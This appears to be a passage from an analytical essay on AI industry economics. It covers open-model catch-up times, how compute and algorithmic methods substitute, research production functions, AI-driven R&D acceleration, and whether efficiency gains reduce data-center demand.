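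Training data also passes from Chinese models to American developers. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines pre-trained its Inkling model independently, then used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the next stage of training. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, notes that this was lawful, whereas the terms of service for GPT and Claude forbid using their outputs this way. Thinking Machines is small compared with OpenAI or Google, so the case doesn't show that the largest American labs learn from Chinese models.

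To check whether one model was trained on another's output, some analysts compare the words and phrases that each overuses. The results suggest that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini as a source of training text. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence, since similar patterns could have other causes.

### Open models catch up in cycles

All of this borrowing and invention should show up in how long open models take to match closed ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, divide the history into three eras and score the main models of each era on tests from that time. In their account, a closed lab opens each era with a new kind of model, and the others then work out what it did and close the gap:

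| Era | Closed model that set the target | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About twice as long as in the next era |
| Reasoning | OpenAI's o1 | DeepSeek's updated R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Anthropic's Opus 4.5 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

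Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time needed to catch up halves with each era. Three eras are very few to draw a trend from, and the last drop was slightly less than half. The result also depends on which model is taken as the start of each era. The starting gap shrank too. Llama 2 trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo by 35.8 points on the combined score, while the first R1 trailed its target by only 12.1.

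Higher test scores don't always mean a model is more useful. Kimi K3 scored above Fable 5 on the combined tests, but SemiAnalysis' own staff preferred Fable for daily work. Developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble public tests, and Lambert thinks Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. Closed labs may also hold finished models back for longer. GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release, so the lag between public releases can understate the lag between the labs.

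A smaller developer can get faster at matching the first model of each era without ever having the best one available. During the agent era, OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average. By the time an open model caught up with Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, the two companies had typically released about three more.

Epoch AI, which places models on a single scale instead of dividing them into eras, found in April that open models' lag had stayed roughly constant. It attributes this to a compute gap that had changed little, and expects that gap to grow as American companies open much larger data centers while export controls restrict Chinese ones. Tang Jie of Zhipu, whose models are among those catching up, has said that the distance between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

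## Whether more compute and better methods can replace each other

How much a smaller developer can gain by copying or inventing better methods depends on how those methods combine with compute. Economists call two inputs substitutes when more of one can make up for less of the other, as with gas and electricity for heating a house. They call them complements when each is of little use without the other, as with a car and its fuel. Many pairs fall in between. Compute and methods can replace each other fairly well when a developer wants to train a model to a level that others have already reached, but less well when it wants to discover something new.

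### The simple model

Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that

capability = F(A × C)

where C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the developer's methods and F is any function that rises with its input. Researchers call the product A × C effective compute. A developer with 10^24 FLOP and methods ten times as efficient gets the same model as a rival with 10^25 FLOP. In this model, doubling efficiency always makes up for halving compute, whatever the scale.

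Because A grows over time, a shortfall in compute is equivalent to a delay:

years of delay = log(shortfall) / log(yearly gain in efficiency)

If methods improve threefold a year, a tenfold shortfall equals 2.1 years of progress. At sixfold a year, it equals 1.3 years.

By the time a smaller developer has made up the shortfall, the large lab will have advanced further, because it can adopt the same methods and also buys more hardware. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Suppose a large lab's training compute grows fourfold a year and everyone's methods improve threefold, so that the lab's effective compute grows 12-fold. A smaller developer whose compute also grows fourfold stays about 11 months behind while this continues. If its compute stays constant, it needs 2.1 years to match the lab's current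 model, but 4.4 years from today to match the one the lab will have a year from now, so its delay grows from 2.1 to 3.4 years.

Better methods therefore make a given level of capability affordable later, but they bring a smaller developer to the frontier only if its rivals don't have them. The model also depends on the assumptions that the gains from separate methods multiply together and that each gain is the same at every scale, but experiments contradict both.

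### What happens when a developer combines methods

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that language-model developers adopted between 2012 and 2023. Its lead author, Hans Gundlach of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also led the study of falling inference prices. The team used ablation: they removed one improvement from a model, retrained it and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. The components they tested included the optimizer, which is the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training, and the way a model keeps track of word order.

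Most of these changes gave a compute-equivalent gain of less than 2. Gundlach and colleagues started from an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before Google introduced the Transformer in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier token. If the separate gains multiplied, a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM. When they compared the two models directly, the gain was 7.9.

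One likely reason is that several of the methods address the same weakness, such as unstable training, so adding a second one helps less. A smaller developer that multiplies the gains reported in separate papers will overestimate how much compute it can do without.

### Gains that grow with compute

To find out whether a method's gain depends on scale, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted each family's results to the equation

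loss − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can eliminate, because text is partly unpredictable. A larger α means the model improves faster as compute grows. The LSTM had an α of 0.067, and the modern Transformer had an α of 0.093.

The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. At the compute levels of 2017, Gundlach and colleagues put the advantage at about 77. From the two exponents, the gain rises by a factor of about 2.4 each time the Transformer's compute grows tenfold:

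10^(0.093 / 0.067 − 1) ≈ 2.4

When two developers both switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the one with more compute benefits more. If it has ten times as much compute as the other, its gain in compute efficiency is 2.4 times as large. To match their new results with LSTMs, the larger developer would need 24 times as much compute as the smaller one, up from ten times before the switch. The smaller developer still needs only ten times its current compute to catch up, but the switch has widened the gap in what their models can do.

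A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text shows the same pattern. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model and relatively little on more text. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that model size and text should grow together. Following the older advice does little harm in a small training run, but the harm grows with the compute budget. By the team's formula, switching to the newer rule gives almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, a gain of 3.4 at 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. The calculation assumes that developers followed the older rule, which is unclear for many models.

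Epoch AI gives multi-query attention as another example, since its memory savings matter much more in large models than in small ones. The example is imperfect because the method greatly sped up decoding even in the small translation model on which it was first tested. Its benefit also comes mainly in serving, and faster serving is not the same as a compute-equivalent gain in training.

Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues arrive at these gains over the LSTM:

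| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and training text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

A decade of new methods might have given only a 20-fold total gain to someone who kept training tiny models, at 10^16 FLOP. Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, would have given about a 32-fold gain over a similar period. Developers that kept scaling up saw gains of thousands-fold from the same methods.

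This complicates the estimates of annual progress. The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Much of that gain may have come from two changes whose value grew as companies bought more chips, rather than from constant invention. The estimates also depend on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to become 63% more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but shows a constant twofold gain, with no yearly improvement, when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

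### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments directly measured the growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs, but the factor of 352 is much less certain. The largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version of the study for extending its results across five orders of magnitude of compute. If the difference between the two exponents is off by up to a quarter in either direction, the total of 3,360 could be anything from 485 to 35,860, even if the fitted curve still matches the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

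The study has no experiments on training data or reinforcement learning. For data, it cites earlier work suggesting a gain of up to 3-fold, well below the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured for small models. Epoch AI notes that in the year before its essay, models improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than methods whose value grows with scale.

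The results also show little about how today's developers differ. DeepSeek, Moonshot and the large labs all use Transformers, and the refinements since 2017 that the study tested barely changed the exponent, which was 0.089 without them. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 250 times as much compute as the endpoint of the study's extrapolation, so DeepSeek has already had most of the benefit that scale brought to the Transformer. The finding would weaken DeepSeek's position only if newer methods, such as reinforcement learning, also work much better with a large lab's compute.

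### Davidson's reply

Researchers have also debated scale dependence because it affects whether AI progress could speed up without more hardware. Davidson gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts yields a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10^25 FLOP. If a company discovers the method and then makes its training runs a thousand times larger, it may credit the whole fourfold gain to the method, though much of it came from the extra chips. A company whose compute stayed constant would gain far less.

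In November 2026, Davidson accepted this argument but replied that the distortion is probably small. He is guessing that AI companies compare a new model with methods from a few months earlier, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. Gundlach and colleagues compared methods across more than a decade, during which the compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year.

Even if he is right about large labs, the correction is larger for a smaller developer, because a tenfold gap in compute is more than a lab's compute grows in a few months. In his example of a 2026 model, cutting compute to a third lowers the gain from 3.3 to 2.5. If that trend continued, a developer with a tenth of the compute would get a gain of about 1.8. The numbers are invented, but they show how a method can be worth adopting for both developers and still benefit the larger one more.

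### How much compute goes into finding methods

A developer that wants to find new methods needs to test them, which takes compute as well. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the total R&D compute spending of three companies with the cost of the final runs that produced their released models:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Amount left for everything else |
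|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

"Everything else" is mostly exploration, including experiments at various scales, but it also covers generating training text and training models that the company never releases. The experiments' share of the arithmetic is probably lower than their share of the spending shown in the table, because experiments keep chips less busy than a final run does when jobs fail and researchers stop to fix mistakes.

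If smaller developers could copy what worked for the large labs, they would need few experiments and could use most of their compute for final runs. MiniMax's higher share for final runs is some evidence of this, but it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12% without the Hailuo family. Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's. Copying evidently doesn't remove the need for experiments, and OpenAI had 24 times as much money for them as Zhipu and 41 times as much as MiniMax.

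Small experiments can also mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A method might also do worse than existing ones in a small test but better in a large one, and a developer without the compute for a large test would drop it. Barnett estimates that about half of past innovations would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2 took, but researchers limited to that compute might not have known which results would hold up at larger scale.

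### Trading researchers for compute

A research production function is a formula that relates the inputs to research to the speed of progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed one in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast the existing staff work. If labour and research compute both grow tenfold, progress is ten times as fast. If only research compute grows tenfold, progress is 2.8 times as fast, so an improvement that would have taken 28 months takes ten.

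The exponents are Greenblatt's judgment, not measurements, and he considers quite different ones plausible:

| Exponents (labour, compute) | Progress with ten times the compute | Labour speed-up needed to offset having a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 2.0 times as fast | 2.7 times |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 2.8 times as fast | 6.6 times |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 5.0 times as fast | 215 times |

Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of less than about 30-fold, and the last figure is outside that range. Even with his central values, a smaller developer would need staff who work 6.6 times as fast as a large lab's to find improvements at the same rate. Hiring 6.6 times as many people wouldn't be enough, because he considers a larger staff much less useful than a faster one. The large labs also pay researchers more, so there is little reason to expect smaller developers to have such an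 advantage.

Faster research doesn't speed up overall AI progress by the same amount. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model made staff about four times as productive, a figure Greenblatt doubts. If staff did work four times as fast, algorithmic progress would be about 2.15 times as fast under his formula. He attributes a third of overall AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, so overall progress would be only 1.75 times as fast.

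### When the scarcer input sets the limit

In Greenblatt's formula, enough labour can always make up for missing compute. Other formulas don't allow this. Economists often use one with an adjustable elasticity of substitution, σ:

research output = (w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is labour and w is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, and at exactly 1 the formula takes the same form as Greenblatt's. This example gives both inputs equal weight and sets each of them, and output, to 1 at the start:

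| σ | Output with ten times the compute | Labour needed to offset having a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 times |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | No amount is enough |

With σ at 0.5 and a tenth of the compute, output cannot exceed 0.2 however many researchers the developer hires, because the researchers don't have enough compute to test their ideas. The large lab is also limited because compute and researchers are complements, so ten times the compute raises its output by only 80% unless it also adds researchers.

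In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute and employees are probably substitutes if a lab uses much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries, and probably complements if that ratio barely changes.

The answer depended on how Whitfill and Wu measured compute. With raw compute, σ was 2.58, which means that labour and compute are good substitutes. When they instead counted the experiments a lab could run at close to the scale of its best model, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more large experiments. The results differ because arithmetic became much cheaper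 relative to salaries, while frontier-scale experiments became more expensive as models grew.

Neither result is reliable enough to settle the question. The sample has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI suggest that R&D spending outside the final runs was about nine times as large as spending on them. If the true ratio of research to training compute were constant, using the wrong value wouldn't affect the estimate of σ. But assuming a constant ratio also means assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and the second estimate depends on that number.

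Which version to use depends on whether small tests predict large-scale results. If they do, researchers can save compute by choosing experiments well, and the first estimate is more reliable. But Paino's experience suggests that they often don't, in which case each idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of compute.

Some models go further and assume that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes this assumption. In its model, if the growth of a lab's R&D compute halves, so does the growth of its AI systems' time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, Whitfill and colleagues project that AI systems will complete half of month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029, as the past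 trend would imply. They chose the assumption partly for simplicity, so the forecast illustrates the effect of a strict compute bottleneck but is not evidence that one exists.

Besides experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists human labour, high-quality data, training compute and the compute that runs AI research assistants as possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done. In this model, cheaper AI can do more of the tasks that AI can already handle, but people still have to do the others, which eventually limits progress. Tadepalli's example is that no number of first-year computer science students would equal Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute,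 so it can't show how much that limits research.

### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

Anthropic offers a recent test of how labour and compute combine, because AI has made research labour much more plentiful there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal data on how fast the company's models were improving. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

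*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that this leaves out the compute for experiments. Researchers who produce more ideas need more chips to test them, so Anthropic had a strong reason to increase its R&D compute in step with its researchers' productivity. Accounting for experiment compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

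Under Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli uses, AI would have to make researchers 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research through labour alone. If research compute grew in step with labour, doubling both would be enough, and labour would account for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms. As a rough check, 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli says the main result doesn't depend on this particular formula.

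The acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyses the tests, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes new public measures, including how a lab allocates its compute. Several years of such figures would show whether research compute rose with AI's contribution.

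If Tadepalli is right, a smaller developer that uses AI to do research will still be short of chips. The developer would have more ideas to test but no more capacity to test them, and the AI researchers also need hardware to run on. Epoch AI warns that large labs can use more copies of the best models for their own research, which could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stays the same.

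### The case for catching up

Diminishing returns are the main argument on the other side. Each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before, so a large lab's extra spending might eventually buy almost nothing. Gundlach and colleagues made this argument in 2025 about what they called "meek" models, which developers train on a fixed budget. Members of the same group returned to it in July 2026. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a developer with a constant budget to one whose budget keeps growing exponentially. Both benefit equally from better chips and better methods. The difference in their loss is

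gap = a × (C_low)^(−α) − a × (C_high)^(−α)

where C_low and C_high are the two developers' effective compute. As both amounts grow, both terms shrink toward zero, and so does the gap.

This can take a long time. Suppose the two start level, shared progress raises effective compute fourfold a year, and the richer developer also triples its budget every year. If α is 0.1 and the part of the loss that training can still remove starts at 1, the low-budget developer is behind by 0.09 after one year. The gap grows to 0.21 after five years, then falls to 0.17 after ten and 0.06 after twenty. By then the richer developer would be spending about 3.5 billion times as much as its rival, so in practice its budget would have stopped growing long before.

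Whether the gap closes depends on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues prove that it always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%. On a measure without a limit, under fairly weak conditions, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, an extremely slow rate. On measures with no obvious limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap can persist or keep growing.

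The same ability can look different on the two kinds of measure. By their estimate, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so a developer with ten times the compute makes roughly 30% fewer errors. Consider a task with many steps, all of which the model has to get right:

| Errors per step, smaller developer and large lab | Success on a 100-step task | Longest task completed half the time |
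|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.7% | 37% and 50% | 69 and 99 steps |
| 0.1% and 0.07% | 90% and 93% | 693 and 990 steps |

As both models improve, the large lab's lead on the 100-step task shrinks from 13 percentage points to 3, but its lead in how long a task it can complete grows from 30 steps to about 300. A company that needs help with short, well-defined jobs would soon have little reason to pay for the better model, while one that wants to hand over whole projects would still benefit from it.

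The argument also requires the low-budget developer to benefit from better chips and methods. Export controls can keep the best chips from Chinese companies, and large labs can keep their methods secret. The argument is also weaker if new methods help more at larger scale, because a developer that stays small then gains less from each one. On a test with a maximum score, the smaller developer still catches up, but later, as long as its effective compute keeps growing. The maximum score must also reflect what users need, because two models can score almost the same on a nearly solved test even if one of them can do much harder work.

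## Whether efficiency gains reduce the need for new data centers

A company that served its models ten times as efficiently could do today's work with a tenth of the chips, or ten times the work with the chips it has. Since early 2025, companies have become much more efficient and have also bought far more chips, although the popular argument for copying smaller developers assumes they would use fewer. This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the purchases, because models also became more useful over the same period.

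### Rebound and the elasticity of demand

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI tokens, recounts William Stanley Jevons's 19th-century argument that more efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper and so led people to use more of it. How much use rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use increases when the price falls by one percent.

Suppose efficiency improves by a factor g, the price falls by the same factor, and the elasticity ε is the same at every price. Use then rises by a factor of g^ε, while each unit of use takes 1/g as much hardware:

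compute needed afterwards ÷ compute needed before = g^ε / g = g^(ε − 1)

A tenfold gain has these effects:

| Elasticity | Use | Compute needed | Share of the expected saving lost to rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.10 times | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | 24% |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 340% |

When the elasticity is above 1, an efficiency gain increases the total need for compute, an outcome known as the Jevons paradox. When it is below 1, increased use offsets only part of the gain, so companies need less hardware than before.

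The formula assumes that providers pass on the whole saving. If efficiency improves tenfold but the price falls only fivefold, use rises 11-fold at an elasticity of 1.5, and the compute needed rises by a factor of 1.1 instead of 3.2. The formula also assumes that chips are available to meet the extra demand and nothing else, such as model quality, changes.

Tokens may also be only part of a task's cost. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on using AI to evaluate work, points out that a cheap model call isn't the same as a cheap evaluation, because an organisation has other costs. Suppose a company spends $1 on tokens for a report and $1 on a person to check it. A tenfold fall in token prices cuts the total from $2 to $1.10. If demand has an elasticity of 1.5 with respect to that total, the company orders about 2.5 times as many reports but needs only about a quarter of the original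 compute. The rebound in demand would be much stronger if AI also took over the checking.

### Estimates of the elasticity

There seem to be no direct measurements of the elasticity of demand for AI. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) looked for estimates for the matrix arithmetic that AI models run on and found only studies of cloud computing, mostly of virtual machines, which are rented portions of a server:

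| What the study covered | Elasticity | Compute needed after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's early cloud service, 2013 | 1.2 | 1.6 times |
| Several groups of virtual machines | 0.63 to 0.94 | 0.43 to 0.87 times |
| Virtual machines at standard and discounted spot prices | about 0.5 | 0.32 times |

These studies reach different conclusions about whether efficiency raises or lowers the need for hardware, and the effect may differ between AI and ordinary cloud computing. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research that found the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Estimates based on smaller price changes may not hold over such a large fall.

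Papers about AI often assume that demand is elastic. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts an elasticity above 1 because lower prices make new uses affordable. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports an elasticity of 1.42, but that figure comes from a simulated market in which the price halves, so it reflects the simulation's design rather than actual customer behavior.

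A rough calculation from actual trends doesn't settle the matter either. The number of tokens that companies process has grown about tenfold a year. The yearly fall in prices was 50-fold on Epoch AI's median estimate and 5- to 10-fold on Gundlach and colleagues'. If lower prices explained all the growth in use, the elasticity would be

log(10) / log(50) ≈ 0.6, or log(10) / log(10) = 1, or log(10) / log(5) ≈ 1.4

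depending on the price measure. These figures are too high if people would have used more AI anyway because the models improved. They could also be too low, because many customers moved to better and more expensive models and never saw the full fall in price. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) is suitably cautious in calling falling prices and rising use "consistent with" a rebound.

### How much of the compute goes to serving

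A gain in serving efficiency directly affects only the chips that serve users. If serving takes a share s of a company's compute and the rest doesn't change, the total becomes

new total ÷ old total = (1 − s) + s × g^(ε − 1)

The most recent figures come from the document Anthropic filed for its stock market listing. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. That is lower than Epoch AI's 40% for 2025, though the two figures may not use the same definitions. With one-third for Anthropic and the earlier estimates for OpenAI and Zhipu, a tenfold gain in serving efficiency would change each company's total compute as follows:

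| Share used for serving | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Zhipu) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1 | 1.11 |
| One-third (upper limit for Anthropic) | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1 | 1.72 |
| Half (OpenAI) | 0.55 | 0.66 | 1 | 2.08 |

Even if Anthropic served its models ten times as efficiently and its customers used no more tokens, it could give up at most 30% of its compute.

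Serving and research overlap somewhat, because a lab also runs models during research to generate training text, attempt practice tasks in reinforcement learning and assist its staff. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. More efficient serving also reduces the compute this work needs, so it could save more than the table suggests. But labs short of compute for experiments have good reason to use the savings for more research, as DeepSeek does with its spare servers at night.

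Anthropic published some figures on compute allocation in September 2026, but they give little information about how much of its total compute goes to customers. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), reports that safety research took 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July, a figure that covers only research compute.

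### What companies did after January 2025

The large labs kept expanding after DeepSeek released R1, even though Nvidia's value had dropped on fears that cheaper AI would require fewer chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the power capacity of the computers OpenAI used as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's spending on cloud computing rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, according to You, Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, about 90 times what it spent in 2023.

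*Photons = Tokens* (2026) attributes an immediate "explosion of demand" to DeepSeek's low prices, but gives no usage figures. The expansion in 2025 is also weak evidence of a rebound, because companies had probably already decided on much of it. Data centers take time to build, and OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on long contracts. Spending in 2026 is more informative because companies had had a year to change their plans, but it still reflects their expectations, which may have been wrong.

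DeepSeek's daily tokens rose 200-fold, but its own need for hardware must have grown much less, since most of those tokens were probably cached input.

Reasoning models and agents have also increased the amount of text a model processes per task. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions now make up most of the traffic on commercial services, and that companies' spending on OpenAI's agents overtook their spending on ChatGPT in April 2026. In *The enduring paradox of the AI economy*, Ferreira (2026) calls the growth in text per task "token amplification", which can raise a customer's bill even as models become more efficient.

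Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows how much difference longer prompts make. It estimates how many output tokens the world's stock of two recent Nvidia systems, the GB200 and GB300, could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all run Moonshot's Kimi K2.6:

| Prompt length | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

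Moving from the shortest prompts to the longest would cancel a 40-fold efficiency gain, even if the number of replies stayed the same. The difference is smaller for agents, because Epoch AI treated every request as new, while agent services can reuse nearly all of a long prompt from the cache. Some of the growth in prompt length is a rebound effect, since many agents would have been too expensive to run at earlier prices.

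### How fast capacity and use are growing

Late-2026 data show no sign that efficiency gains have stopped the expansion. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the slowdown could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

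In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares 4.6-fold growth in the capacity to run agents with 2.6-fold growth in total computing capacity. Output per unit of computing capacity therefore rose by a factor of about 1.8 (4.6 / 2.6), while total computing capacity still more than doubled.

These growth rates put the possible saving from better serving in perspective. Suppose all the world's AI compute were divided like Anthropic's, serving became ten times as efficient overnight, and nobody used any more tokens. The need for compute would fall by 30%. At a growth rate of 2.6 times a year, it would be back at its old level in

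log(1 / 0.7) / log(2.6) ≈ 0.37 years

or about four and a half months. If half the compute went to serving, the delay would be about seven and a half months. A one-time gain would therefore postpone construction more than it would prevent it, unless growth also slowed. Further efficiency gains every year would save more, but the industry has had such gains for several years, and the growth rates already include their effect.

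AI use seems to be growing faster than the capacity to serve it. Epoch AI estimates that, for a fixed model and prompt length, the world's inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year. Google's token count has grown about tenfold a year, and Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimates that the total for all providers has grown at about the same rate. Providers can keep up only if they cut the hardware needed per token by a factor of about 2.9 each year or have idle chips to draw on. They have kept up partly by serving smaller and more efficient models. Without those gains, they would have needed more hardware or had to turn customers away.

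However, use may be growing from a low level compared with capacity. Exponential View's total comes to about 5 billion tokens a second. If a request has eight input tokens for every output token, the ratio Epoch AI assumes for Google, that is about 560 million output tokens a second. The GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced 20 billion a second with short prompts, so the traffic would have filled less than 3% of their capacity, and these chips were only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The true share was higher because many of the chips were doing research or running models larger than Kimi K2.6, and many prompts were longer. Still, the calculation doesn't suggest that ordinary chat traffic was close to using all the available capacity.

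Epoch AI's warning of a shortage depends on how far heavy use spreads. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day on AI. If the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily all used as much as people at these companies, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what the chips could produce with the longest prompts. But these are rich technology companies whose employees don't pay for their own tokens, so their use is a poor guide to how much other employers would buy.

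### Spending and electricity

Companies are investing heavily because they expect use to keep growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Fitch estimates that the five largest will spend $750 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. Anthropic has also signed chip contracts worth $800 billion, according to Downing. At the company's third-quarter rate of spending, these contracts would last 20 years, so it must expect to use far more compute than it does now.

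In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power needs of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. By July, Epoch AI was comparing AI's power use to that of New York state, while noting that a single chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in 10 seconds. Total power use is large despite the low energy use per query because of the number of requests and the amount of research.

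Gillin reports that data centers of all kinds used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, a share that forecasters expected to triple by 2028. Worldwide, data centers' electricity use was on track to double by 2030, to about as much as Japan uses. Some computer scientists have suggested that data centers could use up to 20% of the world's electricity by 2035, far above official projections.

The best-known official forecast is *Energy and AI*, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) published in April 2025. Its main projection was about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 1,200 in 2035. The IEA also modelled other outcomes for 2035:

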